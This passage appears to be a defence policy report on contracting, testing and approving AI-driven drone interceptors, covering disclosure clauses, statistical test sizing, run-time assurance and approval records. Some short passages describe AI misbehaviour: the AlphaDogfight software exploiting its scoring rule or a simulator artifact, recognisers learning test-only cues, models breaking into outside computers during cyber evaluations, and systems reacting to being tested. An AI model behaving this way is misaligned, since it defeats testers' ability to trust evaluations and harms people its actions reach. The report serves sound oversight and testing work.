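> 1. "Learned component" means any part of the system whose behaviour results from training on data or in simulation, including its weights.
> 2. Thirty days before acceptance tests begin, the supplier shall deliver a training record for each learned component. The record shall state the data sources, scoring rule, simulator, software version and fingerprint of the weights.
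> 3. With that record, the supplier shall deliver the results of all tests of the component, including tests of rejected versions. It shall give results and numbers of trials separately for each type of object, each light and weather condition, and each number of interceptors. It shall list every known failure and unexplained behaviour, and mark any untested condition in the operating envelope as "not tested".
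> 4. The buyer, and any laboratory it appoints, may run the delivered version in the supplier's simulator or another simulator, choose the test conditions without telling the supplier, and inspect the logs. They shall use this access only to evaluate and safely operate the system, and not to train a competing model.
> 5. If the supplier learns of any behaviour, wherever it occurred, that could lead to an attack on a crewed aircraft or a person, it shall report it within 24 hours. It shall report other new failures monthly. These duties last as long as the buyer uses the system.
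> 6. A statement in good faith that the system is unreliable, or that its reliability is unknown, is not a breach of this clause and does not by itself restrict the buyer's use.
> 7. If the supplier omits information that it knew or that its records contained, the buyer may reject the delivery, suspend payment and recover the cost of repeating the affected tests. If the supplier deliberately concealed the information, the buyer may terminate the contract.

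The operating envelope in item 3 means the places, conditions, targets and tasks for which the system has been tested and approved. At this stage it can only be proposed, so the buyer should attach it to the contract. Otherwise the supplier could define it as the conditions it tested, and nothing would count as "not tested".

Item 4 lets the buyer choose the test conditions in secret so that the supplier cannot tune the interceptors to them. Each later update would need a new set of records, and the terms requiring those records also govern who may install the update.

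### What existing documents require

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, is a good starting point for British project teams. Engineers normally trace each written requirement to the code that implements it, but the ministry acknowledges that they often cannot do this when the behaviour is learned. The project team must then show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirement.

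The ministry also requires teams to document where all training and test data came from, including data from other companies. A model for real-world use must come with enough information for people to judge its risks. This information should include assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses. These rules cover much of items 2 and 3 in the illustrative clause.

Other parts of the policy are weaker because they use "should", which marks recommended practice, rather than "must", which marks a requirement. Developers *should* justify and document the measures of performance they use to optimise a design, which for the interceptors would include the scoring rule. Teams *should* consider access to data, algorithms and models in contract terms, but could decide against it and still comply. The ministry also described the policy as in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting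 tools were still in development. A team that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply.

Goussac and Boulanin want states to publish what they expect of suppliers, including specific acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test protocols. This would spare both sides repeated requests for documents before the contract. They also suggest using the contract to make suppliers share the documents a legal reviewer needs. They do not propose values for the error rates, but a buyer can publish the types of requirement in advance and set the numbers for each purchase from T and m.

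The newest relevant US document is the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September. It requires software projects to keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". The record is part of a package of evidence that also includes a software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components.

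This requirement does not cover the learned behaviour of the product the department buys. If the supplier's programmers used an AI assistant to write the interceptors' radio software, the record would identify the assistant but would not describe what the interceptors do near a friendly jet. The requirement appears in a part of the instruction about AI in software development, and *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) presented it that way.

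The record could arguably be read more broadly, because it is supposed to help people assess and trace "AI-driven components", and an interceptor's neural network could be one. Even then, the supplier would list the network's version and datasets, but could leave out the scoring rule and every known failure.

The department's organisations must set measurable performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them during use. A buyer can cite this duty when asking a supplier for test results broken down by condition, but the duty falls on the buyer's side and does not by itself oblige the supplier to disclose anything.

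The department must also require suppliers to report critical or actively exploited security vulnerabilities. An interceptor that mistakes a helicopter for a drone at dusk may have no such vulnerability, so its supplier could comply fully without reporting the mistake. The deadline and reporting channel for vulnerabilities would still be a useful model for item 5.

### What the supplier cannot or will not disclose

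A contract can make the developers state what they looked for and how hard they looked, but it cannot make them disclose a behaviour that nobody has seen. A report of no failures is weak evidence after 50 simulated engagements at dusk and considerably stronger evidence after 50,000, which is why the developers report the number of trials under item 3.

Sometimes another company has the missing information, for example if the supplier built its target recogniser on a commercial image model whose developer never published the training data. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that teams cannot always check such components as fully as custom-made software, and requires suppliers to argue convincingly that using them does not undermine confidence in the result. The buyer can ask the supplier to pass its disclosure duties on to subcontractors. If the developer refuses, the buyer should treat that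 part of the record as blank and rely more on tests and programmed boundaries.

Suppliers reasonably fear losing trade secrets, particularly those in their training data. Law360's *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* points out that a government with rights to a dataset could train its own model without seeing the supplier's source code. A company that spent years recording drones in flight could therefore lose its advantage by handing over the recordings.

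The buyer can often get the safety information without taking the supplier's data. For example, buyers often worry that the supplier tested the recogniser on images also used to train it, which would inflate the results. An outside laboratory bound by a confidentiality agreement could compare the two sets and report only how much they overlap. This costs money and requires the buyer to trust the laboratory, but it keeps the recordings away from anyone who might compete with the supplier.

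Classification can be harder to get around. British policy requires a model trained on classified data to have at least the same classification as the data, which may exclude some testers. Export controls can prevent a foreign buyer from receiving data or models as well as hardware, so the buyer should find out what the supplier's government will release before signing the contract. A list of failures is also sensitive, because an enemy that learned the interceptors failed in low sun could attack at dawn. The commander and operator need the same information but may not be cleared to read the full report, so the buyer should order a short version for the unit that lists the conditions in which the interceptors are unreliable.

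Finally, the supplier may deliver everything on the list and the buyer may still learn very little. A 600-page training record can satisfy a checklist without showing how often the interceptors attack the wrong aircraft. Goussac and Boulanin warned that demanding assurances is different from verifying them. A department with few qualified staff may be tempted to count documents instead of checking them. The buyer can guard against this by tying each item to a decision. For example, results by light condition determine the hours when the commander may activate the group. If nobody can name a decision an item would affect, the buyer should consider dropping it and using the time to reproduce a few of the supplier's most important results.

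### Stated limits and restrictions on use

A supplier that discloses a weakness may also want to limit how the buyer uses the system. US policy now rules out some of these limits. In NSPM-11, the White House told national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, or disable or degrade it. The agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* called this the memorandum's most striking provision, because a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own.

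The provision concerns what a company is *able* to do, so a promise not to interfere may not be enough. If the interceptors needed a monthly licence code from the supplier, the supplier could ground them by withholding it. The buyer should have that feature removed. A programmed boundary around a civilian airport is different if the buyer has approved it and controls the settings.

Agency heads must also, as far as the law permits, direct the termination of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This extends to subcontractors, so an interceptor company could be affected by the behaviour of the firm that supplied its image model. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing or urgent operations, and must report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Crowell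 & Moring, a law firm, expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

The memorandum names no company, but it followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the military's use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Pentagon officials insisted on being able to use the models for all lawful purposes. They argued that a private company should not decide how the armed forces operate, and said they did not intend to use the models in the ways Anthropic feared. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged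 the designation in court.

Each side had a point that matters to a buyer. A developer may know of failures that a commander has never seen, and it has good reason not to sell a product for a task at which it expects that product to fail. But the armed forces are accountable for military decisions, and they cannot safely depend on a weapon that a company might withdraw during a war. A company could also present a moral or commercial objection as a technical one.

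A contract can separate the supplier's claim about reliability from the restriction on use. If a supplier says its interceptors are unreliable within two kilometres of crewed aircraft, the buyer should ask for the test results behind that figure and have its own testers check it. The approving official can then keep the limit, change it, or ignore it and accept the risk, with the supplier's warning attached to the signed decision.

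NSPM-11 does not forbid suppliers from giving such a warning, and it requires the military's AI to be reliable and tested. But a company that fears losing its contracts may describe its product's limits vaguely or omit them. Item 6 of the illustrative clause is meant to reduce that fear, although it cannot bind an agency head deciding whether the company's conduct fits a forbidden pattern. The buyer should therefore ask its lawyers to confirm in writing, before bids arrive, that the agency will treat a stated reliability limit as disclosure.

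## Checking the supplier's account by test

Once the contract gives the buyer the supplier's records and the right to test, testers can check whether the records are accurate. They can also put an upper limit on the failure rate, but this may take far more trials than a buyer expects. If the operator stops only nine dangerous failures in 100, the buyer needs about 27,300 sorties without a dangerous failure to show that the interceptors meet the risk tolerance. (All figures for the interceptors remain invented.)

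### What the Pentagon's manual covers

The main US guidance is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing (testing under realistic conditions of use) of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual requires testers to keep a set of test data that shares nothing with the training data and that the developers never see. The set must include unfamiliar conditions and allow for erroneous inputs. Testers must also evaluate the learned component as part of the whole system, including its operators.

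But the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produced the interceptors' manoeuvre policy. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it would cover a target recogniser trained on labelled images. The Department of Defense plans to update the manual when test procedures for the excluded methods mature. Until then, the manual gives project teams no official procedure for testing how the drones fly. Most of its advice would also work for a manoeuvre policy, so the buyer can write that advice into the test plan.

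The manual appears to be current. DOT&E, which issued it, still presented it on the web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* in March 2026. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* recorded no replacement for the manual's parent instruction up to 8 April. The buyer should check again before testing starts, partly because the manual relies on the autonomous weapons directive, which is due for an update. For tests during development, the buyer can also use the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which the Department of War describes as recommended practice.

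### Five stages of testing

The buyer should start with the cheapest tests, because a bad result may make the expensive ones unnecessary.

Testers begin by trying to reproduce the supplier's results. They check the fingerprint of the weights and run the delivered software through a sample of the same simulated engagements. Suppose the supplier reported two dangerous failures in 10,000 engagements at dusk, and the testers find three in 1,000. If the supplier's rate were correct, only about one in 900 samples of that size would contain three or more failures, so the software, the settings or the report is probably wrong. Testers should use the delivered file rather than a retrained copy, because training twice on the same inputs can produce different models. They should also test it on the drone's own computer, since compressing a network to fit on board can change its behaviour.

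Matching results suggest that the supplier reported accurately, but it may have tested too few conditions. Testers therefore move on to the whole operating envelope, including everything marked "not tested". With five types of object, four kinds of light, four group sizes, three kinds of weather and a radio link that either works or doesn't, there are 480 combinations. Testers can cover every pair of conditions with a careful selection of just over 20 engagements. They could still miss a fault that requires three conditions at once, such as low sun, rain and a jammed link. Covering every set of three conditions takes at least 80 engagements. Testers also need to repeat each combination if the fault appears only some of the time.

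The test report should give the results for each condition separately, because the enemy chooses when to attack. Suppose the interceptors fail once in 50 sorties in low sun and never at other times. If one test sortie in 100 takes place in low sun, the average failure rate across the test is one in 5,000 sorties. But if the enemy always attacks at dawn, when the sun is low, the interceptors will fail once in 50 sorties.

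Testers then deliberately search for failures. A search program can vary the sun's angle, the background and the target's path, keep the changes that bring an interceptor closer to a friendly aircraft, and repeat. Testers can also feed the software random inputs, or compare it with a similar program and investigate where the two disagree. They could compare the interceptors' trained policy with proportional navigation, although a disagreement may only mean the policy has found a better path.

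A search for failures makes them look more common than they are, so testers also have to estimate how often the dangerous conditions occur. Suppose flight records suggest that a glider will pass in front of a low sun during an engagement once in 2,000 sorties, and the interceptors attack it half the time. That fault alone would cause one failure in 4,000 sorties, more than twice the permitted rate of one in 9,100. A few hundred simulated runs could reveal the fault, whereas 3,000 ordinary sorties would have a 47 per cent chance of missing it.

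Testers then run the interceptors in groups, because any two may interfere with each other and 40 drones form 780 pairs. They can fly 5, 10, 20 and 40 together, remove some mid-flight, jam the links of others, or show the whole group the same confusing object. The Department of Defense requires testers to document emergent behaviour, which means unexpected, unprogrammed patterns that arise from interactions.

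Finally, operators from the unit repeat the planted-fault trial with the faults found in the search and the group runs. The manual calls for an evaluation of users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and the trial measures this as m, the share of faults the operators stop. If m is lower than before, the permitted failure rate also falls, and the buyer needs more clean sorties.

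### The rule of three

Suppose the interceptors complete n sorties without a dangerous failure. The failure rate, r, may still be above zero, because a flawed system can have a lucky run. If the sorties are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about another, the chance of a clean record is:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

The buyer wants to rule out any rate so high that a clean record would be very unlikely. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5 per cent:

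e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a buyer who sees 300 sorties without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 100. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below r, the buyer needs 3/r sorties without a failure.

If one failure occurs, the buyer has to find the rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no more than one. Solving e^(−rn) × (1 + rn) = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 4.74, so the trial becomes more than half as long again:

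| Share stopped, m | Permitted r | Sorties needed with no failures | Sorties needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 | 28,500 |
| 0.09 | 1 in 9,100 | 27,300 | 43,200 |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 |

If all 40 interceptors flew once a day, 3,000 sorties would take 75 days and 27,300 would take 683 days. Testing the system therefore takes much longer when the operator is weak.

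The buyer should decide before the trial what happens after a failure. If it stops at 27,300 sorties when there are no failures but extends the trial to 43,200 after one, a system exactly at the limit can still pass after a failure, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to nearly 8 per cent. If the supplier retrains the network after the failure, the count should start again, because the earlier sorties tested a different system.

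The supplier also needs a safety margin, because interceptors that only just meet the requirement will probably fail the trial. If they fail on average once in 9,100 sorties, they have only a one in 20 chance of completing 27,300 without a failure. Interceptors ten times as reliable have a 74 per cent chance.

### Why the sorties are not independent

The rule of three treats each sortie as independent evidence, but 40 copies of the same network flying in the same conditions provide much less evidence than 40 independent trials. In the extreme case, any given condition makes all 40 fail or none. The 27,300 sorties then count as only 683 group flights, and the rule gives an upper limit of one failure in about 228 group flights.

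In intermediate cases, statisticians use a rough correction for the effective number of trials:

effective n = n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here k is the number of drones in each flight and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With k = 40 and ρ = 0.1, the 27,300 sorties provide as much evidence as about 5,600 independent ones. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare, so they have to assume a value and justify it.

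Flying on similar days causes the same problem. Six hundred flights in one clear summer provide little evidence of how the interceptor performs in fog or snow. A sortie with no friendly aircraft nearby should not count as evidence that the interceptor wouldn't attack one. The buyer should spread the trials across seasons, times of day, places and targets, and ask for the number of separate days and group flights as well as the number of sorties.

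The separate limit on several strikes in a single raid is one in 100,000 raids. Demonstrating that a system meets it would take 300,000 group flights in which this never happened, or more than 800 years of testing at one flight a day.

### What simulation can add

A simulator can run tests in large numbers. If each engagement lasts five minutes and the simulator runs 100 times faster than real time, one computer can complete 27,300 engagements in about 23 hours. Testers can also study collisions without endangering anyone, or repeat a failure while changing only the angle of the sun.

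Those engagements measure the failure rate of the simulated interceptor. If the simulated glare is too weak, 27,300 dawn runs without a failure give little reason to trust the real drone at dawn. This risk is greatest when the tests use the simulator in which the supplier trained the policy.

The Department of Defense requires testers to validate a simulator before they use it to complement live data, and to focus on how faithfully it represents the system's performance and environment. Testers cannot directly validate a very low failure rate. Even 300 live sorties without a failure would show only that the rate is probably below one in 100. That result is consistent with a simulated rate of one in 10,000, but also with a true rate 50 times higher.

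Testers can instead compare the simulator's predictions with measurements they can take on every flight, such as the distance at which the interceptor recognises a target or how close it comes to other aircraft. They should record the predictions before flying. Suppose the simulator predicts that an interceptor will pass within 50 metres of a friendly drone on 1 per cent of sorties, or three in 300, but it does so on 18. The testers can then conclude that the simulator underestimates the danger, without anyone having been hurt.

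The live flights should include conditions in which the simulator predicts trouble, since accurate predictions for a clear afternoon give little reason to trust it in rain at dusk. Where its predictions differ from the flight results, the supplier has to correct the simulator and the testers have to check it on new flights, because it will match the old flights it was adjusted to fit.

### Tactics learned in AlphaDogfight

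DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials show how a policy can win in simulation with tactics that a training officer would forbid. Eight teams developed software to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one gun fights. In the final in August 2020, software from Heron Systems, a Maryland company, won all five fights against a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*).

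Heron's software turned directly towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*. Pilots in Air Force and Navy training contests normally may not face each other directly or come within 500 feet. The distance prevents accidents, and it also matters in combat because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

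The human pilots' rule reflects dangers that a simulated gun fight may leave out. Adding more points to the scoring rule can also create problems. DeMay and colleagues warned that frequent rewards for "good" behaviour tend to encourage actions the developers did not intend.

The simulator also gave the software the advantage of perfect information about both aircraft. Aviation Today (2020) pointed out that this never happens in actual combat. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, suggested that the software could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" in the simulator, though he did not claim to have found one.

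The five victories were evidence of skill within the rules of the contest. Heron's software also shot down 213 computer-controlled opponents and lost 16 times, but these results don't measure how often it nearly collided. For the interceptors, testers should record the closest approach to every other aircraft and what lay in the line of attack, even when the interceptor hits its target. They should not reject a tactic just because a human pilot wouldn't use it. They can disregard the danger of debris to a cheap drone designed to hit its target, but not the danger to a friendly jet behind the target.

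### The X-62A flights

DARPA then moved from simulation to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that machine-learning software can fly. A joint team carried out 12 test flights in December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems, but some differences from the simulated results. Engineers could revise the software after a flight and fly it again within hours.

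In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a piloted F-16. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the testers began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and ended with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the software independently, but never had to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft were little more than a second apart, so even a pilot in the cockpit had almost no time to correct a late mistake. Building up gradually let the team find problems while there was still room to recover.

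The team also dealt with the weakness that AlphaDogfight had exposed. It trained and tested the software for compliance with combat training rules, collision avoidance and clear lines of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). It did so "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning that nobody could yet prove mathematically that the software would comply. A buyer can do the same by turning each safety rule into something testers can measure.

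The flights are weaker evidence of reliability. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Even if all 21 flights had used identical software and none had failed, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 13 per cent per flight. Each flight included several test points, which add some evidence, but they are not independent. Rapid revision helps improve software, but it makes the failure rate harder to measure because no single version was tested on all the flights.

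The X-62A also used no real-world sensors and faced no jamming or uncooperative opponents, as *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. In its follow-on programme, DARPA plans to study several aircraft acting together on incomplete information, which is closer to the problem of the 40 interceptors.

Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, said the programme's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with collaborative combat aircraft, the service's planned autonomous drones for air combat and other missions. Demonstration flights can show that such aircraft are capable of a task. To estimate their failure rate, a buyer would also need to know how many sorties they flew with one unchanged software version, the conditions they flew in, and how often someone intervened.

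### When behaviour changes after the test

Kendall also said that a person who tried to intervene in a fight between such aircraft would lose. So although a safety pilot can take over at any moment during a test, there may be nobody who can do so in combat. If testers count only accidents, they give the software credit for those the safety pilot prevented. They should count every intervention as a possible failure, then replay the flight in a simulator to estimate what would have happened if the safety pilot had not taken over.

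A test range can also give the software clues it will not have in use. Suppose testers fit every friendly drone with a flashing beacon for safety, and the interceptors' recogniser learns to treat flashing lights as a sign of a friend. The interceptors could pass hundreds of trials and then attack a friendly drone that had switched its beacon off. Testers can vary such clues or remove them in simulation, where a mistake harms nobody. They can also run the recogniser on patrols with the attack function disabled and compare the targets it selects with those it selected on the range. These patrols show which targets it selects, but not how the group would behave once an attack began.

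The enemy will adapt as well. If attackers learn that the interceptors ignore objects with beacons, they will fit beacons to their own drones. Conditions at the base may also change without anyone intending it, for example when a flying club moves in nearby.

More capable AI systems may respond to the test itself. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models had broken into outside organisations' computers during the developers' own cyber evaluations. A small manoeuvre policy can react to anything that makes a test look different from a real attack, though there is no reason to think it understands that it is being tested.

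### Who does the checking

In the United States, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of major weapons. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over inadequate testing, and it reports to the defense secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, and ended its contractor support, at least temporarily. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered rapid deployment. He expected the changes to save more than $300 million a year.

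The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the cuts reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing but also streamlined some processes. Remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cited GAO figures showing that authorised civilian posts had fallen from 126 to 30 and programmes under oversight from 265 to 173.

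Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and said he had provided no analysis to justify them. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicted that the money wasted on faulty weapons would eventually far exceed the savings. The GAO's evidence comes partly from employees with an interest in a larger office, and a loss of capacity does not prove that a defective weapon has reached troops. But those employees are also best placed to know which tests they no longer have time to examine.

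Fast purchases receive especially little oversight. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition pathway, a route for fielding weapons quickly. Staff told the GAO they worried that the military services could use this route to avoid some operational tests. If the buyer uses it for the interceptors, DOT&E may not review the test plan.

By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from public view. An official said adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That danger is plausible, but without the reports, outsiders and foreign buyers find it harder to learn which weapons failed their tests and why.

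Goussac and Boulanin argued that states need their own capacity to test suppliers' claims if they are to meet their legal obligations and policy commitments on military AI. For the interceptors, the buyer should name the testers, reserve the range and set aside the money before signing the contract. If it can afford only 3,000 sorties, it should tell the approving official that even a test with no failures could not rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, about nine times the permitted rate.

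## Deciding whether to approve, and on what conditions

Suppose the buyer can afford only 2,000 test sorties, and the interceptors complete all of them without a dangerous failure. (These figures are also invented.) Two thousand sorties are too few to show that the interceptors meet the risk tolerance, but the base commander wants them before the next raid. The approving official can refuse, approve them for the whole operating envelope, or grant a conditional approval, which permits use only for a set time, place, task or number of vehicles.

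### From evidence to decision

The official should start by comparing the evidence with the tolerance. By the rule of three, 2,000 clean sorties show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate, r, is below 1.5 in 1,000. One operator with 40 drones stops 9 per cent of failures, so the upper limit on harm is:

0.0015 × (1 − 0.09) = 13.7 in 10,000 sorties

The tolerance, T, is 1 in 10,000, so the harm could be almost 14 times T, or it could be acceptable. The official cannot tell which from this trial. Interceptors that failed once in 9,100 sorties, the highest rate the official can permit, would have an 80 per cent chance of completing 2,000 without a failure, but interceptors that failed once in 1,000, nine times that rate, would still have a 14 per cent chance.

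Next, the official should find out what the figure leaves out, since it holds only if the sorties were independent. If the drones flew in groups of nine and their results had a correlation of 0.1, the 2,000 sorties would provide only as much evidence as about 1,100 independent ones, and the limit on r would rise to 2.7 in 1,000. The official also needs a list of untested conditions, missing records and guesses. The unit can easily avoid some of these gaps. If nobody has tested the interceptors in snow, it can keep them on the ground when it snows. But if nobody knows how they respond to gliders, and gliders appear without warning, the unit needs more tests or a barrier that works whatever the object is.

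Full approval makes sense when the evidence covers the whole envelope and the upper limit on harm is within T. Conditional approval makes sense when enforceable restrictions bring the limit within T and keep the system out of untested conditions. Otherwise the official should refuse and say what evidence would change the decision. After a refusal, the unit could still fly patrols with the attack function disabled and collect some of that evidence.

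Approving the system on the condition that operators "remain vigilant" amounts to full approval, because that condition changes neither r nor m, the share of failures the operator stops.

### Conditions that can replace monitoring

If the operator cannot catch most failures, the conditions have to make failures less likely or less harmful:

| Limit on | Example for the interceptors | How it helps | How it can fail |
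|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only inside the base's closed airspace | Keeps most crewed aircraft out of reach | A lost aircraft flies in |
| Time | Activate for 20 minutes at most, when no friendly aircraft are flying | The commander's picture of the airspace is still fresh | The raid lasts longer |
| Target type | Attack only objects below 300 metres and slower than 60 metres per second | Excludes most jets by measurement, without relying on the learned recogniser | Helicopters also fly low and slowly |
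| Number of vehicles | Nine in the air at once | The operator can attend to each one, and a shared fault does less damage | A large raid gets through |

During a raid, a commander who has 40 interceptors but permission to launch only nine will want to launch the rest. The supplier should therefore program that limit into the launch software. A named officer could have the power to override it, because a commander may have good reason to exceed it, but the software should log each override for later review.

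### Run-time assurance

A programmed limit can also act while the drone is flying. In run-time assurance, a simpler mechanism that engineers have verified monitors the learned network flying the interceptor. If the network is about to break a safety rule, the mechanism disconnects it and hands control to a basic program that turns the drone away and breaks off the attack.

Engineers need to work out how far before a boundary the mechanism must act. Suppose an interceptor flies straight at the boundary at 60 metres per second and can turn with an acceleration of 24 metres per second squared. Its turning radius is the speed squared divided by the acceleration, or 150 metres, so it gets 150 metres closer before it is flying parallel to the boundary. The mechanism checks the position ten times a second and needs another 0.2 seconds to take over, so the interceptor can travel up to 18 metres before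 it starts to turn. If the measured position can be wrong by 10 metres, the mechanism must act at least 178 metres before the boundary.

Without wind, this is the worst case, because any other heading or a lower speed leaves more room. The result does not depend on what the network commands before the mechanism takes over, so engineers can verify the boundary without being able to predict those commands.

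The method works only for rules that a simple device can check without the learned recogniser, such as limits on position, height and speed.

### The interceptors after 2,000 clean sorties

Suppose the interceptors have an independent cut-off of this kind, and it stops a share c of the dangerous failures that the operator misses. The upper limit on harm becomes:

r × (1 − m) × (1 − c)

With r at 1.5 in 1,000, the official has these options:

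| Arrangement | m | c | Upper limit on harm per 10,000 sorties | Within T? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 drones, no cut-off | 0.09 | 0 | 13.7 | No |
| 9 drones, no cut-off | 0.4 | 0 | 9 | No |
| 40 drones with the cut-off | 0.09 | 0.9 | 1.4 | No |
| 9 drones with the cut-off | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |

The cap alone achieves little because it raises m only to 0.4. The cut-off accounts for most of the reduction in harm, but the harm would still exceed T without the cap. Five operators with eight drones each would have the same m as one operator with nine. The base could then fly all 40 drones, although a shared fault could affect all of them.

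With nine drones, c must be at least 89 per cent. Stopping 90 of 100 planted failures would not be enough to show this, because c could still be as low as 82 per cent, which would put the harm at 1.6 in 10,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that c is high enough, the cut-off must stop at least 95 of 100 planted failures, or all 26 in a trial of 26.

They should run this trial on failures that the operator misses. Suppose that out of 100 dangerous failures the operator stops 40, and the cut-off, tested separately, stops 90. If the operator also misses all ten that get past the cut-off, the cut-off stops only 50 of the 60 that the operator misses. That makes c 83 per cent and the harm 1.5 in 10,000.

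Testers also need to check the calculation's assumptions about the cut-off. They should confirm that the learned software cannot switch it off, that the cut-off reacts in time on a real drone at full speed, and that it works when an enemy jams the satellite signals. They need to know where the drones go after the cut-off triggers, because nine interceptors that turn back together could collide or come down on people. They should also count how many correct attacks the cut-off stops.

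The approval should expire. Otherwise, a temporary exception may become permanent because nobody reviews it. If the approval lasts 90 days and nine interceptors each fly once a day without a dangerous failure, the unit would add 810 sorties, for a total of 2,810, and the limit on r would fall to 1.07 in 1,000. With the cut-off, the limit on harm for 40 drones would be 0.97 in 10,000, so the official could consider lifting the cap. The extra sorties count only if the software has not changed and the flights resemble real engagements. Any dangerous action that the operator or the cut-off stopped counts as a failure. The unit would also learn little from flying nine drones about how 40 behave together, so it would have to fly larger groups on a range before the official lifted the cap.

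### Recording the decision

When the official accepts the remaining risk, the signed record should let someone who was not in the room reconstruct the decision and see who disagreed. For the interceptors it could be as short as this:

In an illustrative approval record, the accepting official gives conditional approval for 90 days to fly at most nine drones, using the software version with the attached fingerprint, inside closed airspace and with the cut-off working. The upper limit on r is 1.5 in 1,000, from 2,000 clean sorties. With m = 0.4 and c = 0.9, the upper limit on harm is 0.9 in 10,000, against T = 1 in 10,000. Behaviour in snow and near gliders is unknown, so the approval excludes flights in snow or when the local gliding club is flying. The lead tester dissents and would refuse approval until the cut-off has passed more tests under jamming, because 0.9 leaves almost no margin.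 The official replies that the unit will not fly if it detects jamming before launch, and accepts the risk that jamming starts during a flight. The official and the users' representative sign the record with their names and the dates.

The dissenters should write their own entries, since the official may soften their objections when summarizing them. If an interceptor later crosses the boundary under jamming, investigators will know that the official had considered the danger and why they accepted it. Even a dissenter who turns out to be wrong helps by making the official give a reason that others can check.

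### The counter-drone memorandum of September 2026

An American official deciding on the interceptors would also have to follow newer rules, including a memorandum Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. There is a case for urgency in the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), which came out of an evaluation of how the Pentagon deals with drones at its installations in the United States.

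Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, ExecutiveGov reported. Every approval step must have a responsible owner, a deadline and a way to escalate disputes. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

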